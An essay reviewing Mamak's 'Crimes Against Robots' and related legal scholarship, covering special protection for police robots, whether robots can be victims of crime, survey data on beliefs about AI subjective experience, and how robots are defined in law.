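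The offence of interfering with rites is probably the easiest to apply. Someone who wrecked a robot while it was helping to conduct a service could be disrupting the service, whatever the robot was worth. Offending religious feelings is harder to apply because it requires a profaned object or place of worship. A robot that recites blessings may not be an object of worship any more than a church loudspeaker is. If a movement worshipped an AI, a robot that embodied the AI might qualify, but a court would first have to decide whether the movement was a religion.

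The offence itself is also controversial. In *Ratio legis of Criminalization of the Offence against Religious Feelings (and Blasphemy)*, Sitarz rejects the usual justification for it and compares it with the law's treatment of other feelings, some of which people may offend without punishment. Her challenge also affects Mamak's argument about love, because he uses the offence as a precedent there too.

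### Police robots

In chapter 8, the protected interest is the authority of the state. The law protects police officers from assault as it protects everyone, and at least some legal systems give officers on duty extra protection. Mamak had asked in his 2022 paper whether robots should have this extra protection too. He holds that it comes from performing police duties rather than from being human. In the book, he argues that since robots can perform these duties, an attack on a robot doing so is an indirect attack on the police as an institution and on the state.

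Mamak therefore proposes special legal protection for police robots performing official duties, by analogy with the provisions on officers. The robot would not need to be capable of being wronged. Its appearance should not matter either, which is an advantage over the ban in chapter 4. An egg-shaped patrol robot would qualify if the police were using it. By the same reasoning, a private company's security robot would not qualify, and damaging a police robot in storage would presumably remain a property offence.

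People have already shot at police robots. Police Magazine describes a seven-hour standoff in Hyannis, Massachusetts, that began with reports of a man holding his mother at knifepoint. Police sent in Spot, a four-legged robot, and the man occasionally fired at it while exchanging gunfire with officers. In an earlier case that the law professor Ryan Calo described to Fortune (2016), police sent a robot to confront a suspect, who shot it with a shotgun. The suspect was charged with resisting arrest for the attack on the robot, not with assault.

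Calo's example supports Mamak's view of why such attacks are wrong, because resisting arrest is an offence against police work, regardless of the robot's price. It also suggests that existing law can sometimes deal with these attacks without a special provision. A gap is more likely when a passer-by knocks over a robot patrolling a street, because there is no arrest to resist.

The most doubtful step is the claim that officers' extra protection has nothing to do with their being human. Officers can be injured or killed, and the state sends them into situations where this is more likely. Under a recent change in Polish law, for example, anyone who attacks a police officer, paramedic, firefighter or other person providing assistance can face between three months and five years in prison, according to Poland Insight's *Stronger Protection for First Responders* (2026). The justice minister, Waldemar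 Żurek, said the aim was to curb impunity for violence against people who provide assistance and to make places such as hospitals feel safer. If the extra protection exists partly for the sake of vulnerable humans, robots should get only part of it, and the penalty for attacking them should be lower.

Mamak also needs to distinguish a police robot from a patrol car, since officers use both to perform their duties. The analogy is most convincing for a robot that gives orders or questions people, because it does an officer's job. A remote-controlled machine that carries a camera into a building is closer to equipment.

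Robert Sparrow sees the matter differently in his essay for Monash Lens. He begins with a young woman on a night out in Brisbane who kicked a dog-shaped robot in the head. He suggests that, as governments and others use AI and robots to spy on people and police them, suspicion and occasional hostility towards robots in shared spaces may even be "a sign of healthy democracy". He concludes that thinking about what our conduct reveals might be a reason to control our tempers, or "to give military and police robots in public streets the boot".

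This follows from his view that an act towards a robot can express an attitude to whatever the robot represents. A man who treats "female" robots worse than "male" ones looks sexist, even if he never mistreats a woman. Similarly, a person who kicks a police robot may be objecting to surveillance. Mamak and Sparrow could therefore agree that the kick is aimed at the state. Mamak considers this a reason for the law to take the kick more seriously, while Sparrow thinks it may sometimes count in the kicker's favour.

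Sparrow makes a suggestion without working out a legal defence. "The boot" could mean a kick, or it could mean getting rid of the robots by political means, which is much easier to justify. His suggestion is also weak in a standoff like the one in Hyannis, where disabling the robot could put people in danger. It is more persuasive for routine patrols. The University of Michigan (2024) report on police robot dogs finds that their use raises concerns about AI being used to surveil and control the public, and calls for close oversight by the public and civil liberties groups. It describes wide adoption by police forces as unlikely in the near future.

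Mamak acknowledges that police robots carry ethical risks, especially if they communicate with citizens or use violence. He intends his proposal for a time when the authorities have either overcome those risks or ignored them. If they have ignored them, the law would give extra protection to machines that perhaps should not be on the street. A legislature could reduce this danger by protecting only robots whose use a statute expressly authorises, and only while they carry out the tasks it allows.

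## Whether a robot can be a victim, and how scholars received the book

The subtitle of Mamak's book, "Crimes Against Robots", suggests that robots are the victims of the offences he discusses. Whether they are depends on what "victim" means. It can mean the person or thing that the offender physically strikes, the holder of the legal interest that the offence exists to protect, or a being that the offender wrongs. A victim in the third sense must have moral status.

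In a murder, one person is all of these. When a vandal smashes a company's van, the van is only the target, and the company holds the interest because the law protects its property. Few people think a company can suffer or deserves the same concern as a human being. The law can therefore treat something as the holder of an interest without settling whether it has moral status, and a legislature could in principle do the same for robots.

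Mamak does not ask for this, because in his argument the robot need only be a target. The protected interest belongs to bystanders in the ban on public violence, to the human partner in the relationship offence, and to the state in the case of police robots. An owner who kicks his robot in an empty garage upsets nobody, and Mamak would not punish him. In *Should violence against robots be banned?*, he cites this tolerance of private violence to show that he is not protecting the moral status of humans indirectly.

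He is less careful at the end of that article, where he writes that the ban could give robots "certain partial rights". Robots would benefit from the ban without having a right under it, just as squirrels benefit from a ban on lighting fires in a dry forest. Even a partial right ought to give robots some protection in the empty garage, but Mamak's draft gives them none there.

### Other accounts of robots as victims

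Other lawyers who ask whether a robot could be a victim tend to assume that it would need rights of its own. Hörnle (2024), in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, gives the subject one short paragraph in a chapter that surveys the whole field. She asks whether section 201 of the German Criminal Code, which can make it a crime to record what someone says, would still apply if the speaker were a robot. She answers that lawyers would have to consider whether advanced robots should have constitutional and other rights, and which ones.

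That answer suits the example because the offence protects a personality right, which belongs to the speaker. Suppose someone secretly records a woman talking to her companion robot. The law presumably protects her words already, but it is harder to say whether it should protect the robot's. Hörnle would ask whether the robot has a right to keep its words private. A lawyer using Mamak's method would ask whether recording them harms the woman. It might, since the robot's replies could reveal a good deal about her.

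Elsewhere in the chapter, Hörnle wonders whether campaigners might one day oppose sex robots for the sake of the robots' dignity, and whether debates about slavery could return. She considers equal rights unlikely as long as robots differ from humans in their bodies, social competence and emotional expressiveness. She thinks great intelligence alone would probably not lead many people to demand equal rights for robots. She and Mamak both expect robots' resemblance to humans to influence the law, but she is predicting when people might grant robots rights, while he wants to protect people who are upset now.

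Hörnle's discussion of robots as offenders is closer to Mamak's approach. Many theorists reject criminal liability for robots because robots lack free will or personhood. Hörnle suggests looking instead at what criminal proceedings do for people. Formally blaming a robot might, for example, reassure an injured person that they were wronged and did not just have bad luck. She does not apply this approach to robots as victims. If she had, she might have reached a position like Mamak's, which she does not cite.

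Hörnle also discusses people who have a reason to destroy a robot. Someone who shoots down an expensive drone to stop it taking pictures may not be able to rely on necessity, a defence that compares the harm done with the harm avoided. German self-defence law has no such test of proportion, but it requires an unlawful attack, and it is unclear whether a machine can carry one out. Mamak's ban could raise the same difficulty, because a frightened pedestrian who hits a humanoid robot blocking her way has publicly treated a life-like robot violently. Under his draft, she would have to rely on whatever general defences the criminal law provides.

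Lintvedt and Sandvik come closer to Mamak's subject in *Robots*, a 2025 entry in a reference work on digital criminology. In a passage on crimes against robots, they report that several experiments have found people, especially children, behaving aggressively towards robots. Some of the children were curious about how the robot would react, and others enjoyed abusing it. Lintvedt and Sandvik claim that treating a robot differently from property would have to be based on the idea that it is sentient or has rights of its own.

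That claim is too strong. Shortly afterwards, Lintvedt and Sandvik mention Mamak's proposal, in a 2022 article, to punish public violence against robots as a violation of public morality, which doesn't require robots to be sentient or have rights. The laws they describe on childlike sex dolls are another counterexample. Norway and the UK treat such dolls as child pornographic material under existing law, and Australia, Germany and Denmark have passed new laws against them, all without having to decide that a doll can be wronged. Lintvedt and Sandvik call child sex robots the most difficult current issue, partly because of the possible effect on real children.

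They also point out that police officers may use force to protect their own lives. A robot can be damaged beyond repair, but it is not alive, so it might use too much force if it followed the same rules. This limits Mamak's comparison between police robots and officers. A legislature could accept his view that attacking a police robot is an attack on the state and still forbid the robot to defend itself as an officer would.

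### Who believes that a machine could be wronged

Most philosophers would want a robot to have some inner life before counting it as a victim in the moral sense. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers who had published in leading AI venues and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. They asked both groups how likely they thought AI was to have subjective experience, meaning that it experiences the world from its own point of view, whether by perceiving things or by feeling pleasure or pain.

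In the May 2024 survey, the median researcher put the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. The medians rose to 25% and 30% for 2034, and to 70% and 60% for 2100. The averages for 2024 were higher than the medians, at about 12% and 16%, because a minority thought subjective experience much more likely than the typical respondent did.

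Participants also said how confident they would need to be that a system had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median was 65% among researchers and 67% among the public. Comparing medians from separate questions is rough, but the gap between 5% and 67% is so large that the public was evidently far from thinking it could wrong the AI of 2024. Neither group was sure that people could tell if a system had experiences.

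Dreksler and colleagues asked the public and researchers about AI systems that respondents were confident had subjective experience. More people agreed than disagreed that the law should protect such systems, but both groups were divided on whether to protect the systems' welfare for its own sake. Support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses, which can hold legal interests although nobody supposes they have feelings. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should not build such systems, compared with 17% of the researchers.

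The questions were about AI systems in general, with or without bodies. If Mamak is right that a body and a face change how people respond, respondents might have been more sympathetic to a humanoid robot. Opinions may also have changed since 2024. Still, the results support his forecast that legislators will not soon base a law on the moral status of robots.

They also suggest that his proposals could become inadequate. Both groups thought it more likely than not that AI systems would have some kind of subjective experience by 2100. If a robot could feel pain, an owner who tortured it at home would not break Mamak's ban. A legislature would then need an offence that protects the robot for its own sake. Mamak's approach allows for such an offence but does not provide one.

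### Endorsements and citations

Three academics recommend the book on the publisher's page for Mamak. One of them, Sabine Gless, a professor of criminal law at Basel who has written about who is to blame when robots cause harm, praises how it combines philosophical concepts with criminal law theory. She opens with "Can you murder a robot?" and answers that Mamak argues the case. This summary is misleading, because murder requires a victim with a life to lose, and the ban he proposes on public violence against robots would carry a fine or a reprimand.

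Gunkel singles out Mamak's reversal of the usual question, from unlawful acts that people commit with robots to improper acts that they commit against them. He also says that Mamak's method "challenges and revolutionizes existing property law". "Challenges" is partly justified, because under the draft ban an owner could commit an offence by kicking his own robot in the street. But "revolutionizes" is an exaggeration, since Mamak leaves the property offences as they are and proposes additional ones.

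Nyholm, whose doubts about love between humans and robots are relevant to the book's sixth chapter, calls Mamak's knowledge of both robot ethics and legal theory the book's unique selling point. He also calls Polish law an illuminating case study.

Publishers print endorsements to sell books, so these are not independent reviews, and none of the three contains an objection. An English-language web search found no journal reviews of the book, though there may be some in Polish.

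Two works cite Mamak without examining any of his arguments. Lintvedt and Sandvik cite the book once, as a source for the statement that people have proposed various strategies for protecting robots beyond the property justification. For the argument from public morality, they cite the 2022 article instead. Dreksler and colleagues cite Mamak's publications from 2022 and 2023 among 22 works, to show that theorists disagree about the moral, legal or political status of AI. This is an odd use of his work, because he takes care to avoid that dispute. Hörnle's chapter, published a year after the book in a volume that Gless co-edited, discusses some of the same topics without mentioning the book.

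### Defining robots and designing them

Mamak's draft ban depends on a definition of robots, and he has since returned to the problem of defining them. In September 2025, he and colleagues published an article on that difficulty in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. It matters more in criminal law than in most fields, because people need to know in advance what the state may punish them for.

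In his 2022 article, Mamak borrowed three explanations of why "robot" is hard to define: experts disagree about the word, its meaning shifts as technology and society change, and science fiction shaped the idea before engineers began building robots. Legal scholars usually settle for a working definition. Michael Froomkin's, which Mamak quotes, requires a sensor or other input, an algorithm that governs the response, and some ability to affect the world outside the machine. Lintvedt and Sandvik note that the engineering body IEEE lists 18 overlapping types of robot, including drones and wearable exoskeletons, and that no comprehensive legal definition exists.

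According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, legislators use a robot's physical form as a proxy for its autonomy because technical standards give little guidance on how to assess autonomy directly. This is risky because new forms are likely to appear. The criticism applies less to Mamak, who chose appearance because people react to it, not because it indicates how autonomous a machine is.

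But Mamak's draft refers to a "life-like robot", and appearance shows only whether something is life-like, not whether it is a robot. A shop mannequin or a waxwork looks more human than many robots do. A man who beats a mannequin in a town square commits no offence under the draft, but he would if the same figure had sensors and a processor inside, even though a bystander may find both beatings equally unpleasant to watch. The bystander could not tell by looking which figure the law protects, although Mamak claims that people could tell this about a robot. He could extend the ban to all life-like figures, which would make it stranger, or define "robot" by what is inside the machine, which he wanted to avoid.

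Sympathy does not always depend on a robot's appearance either. Lintvedt and Sandvik mention people who name their robot vacuum cleaners and soldiers who have held memorial services for military robots.

In a later book, *Ethics in Human-like Robots*, Mamak turns from punishing people to improving robots. He assumes that design choices are not neutral and recommends ways to make human-like robots serve people better. One chapter, on human likeness and moral patiency, returns to the question of whether a robot can be wronged. In his 2026 article *Ethics of the Design of Animal-like Robots*, he observes that ethicists have paid considerable attention to the risks of robots that look human. His proposed ban also covers robots that look like animals.

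This work on design suggests an alternative to the ban. The manufacturer decides whether a robot has a face and whether it whimpers when someone hits it. If the aim is to spare bystanders, a legislature could regulate some of those choices for robots that work in public, instead of fining people who kick them. This would disadvantage people who like robots with faces and users who find a machine easier to deal with when it resembles a living thing.
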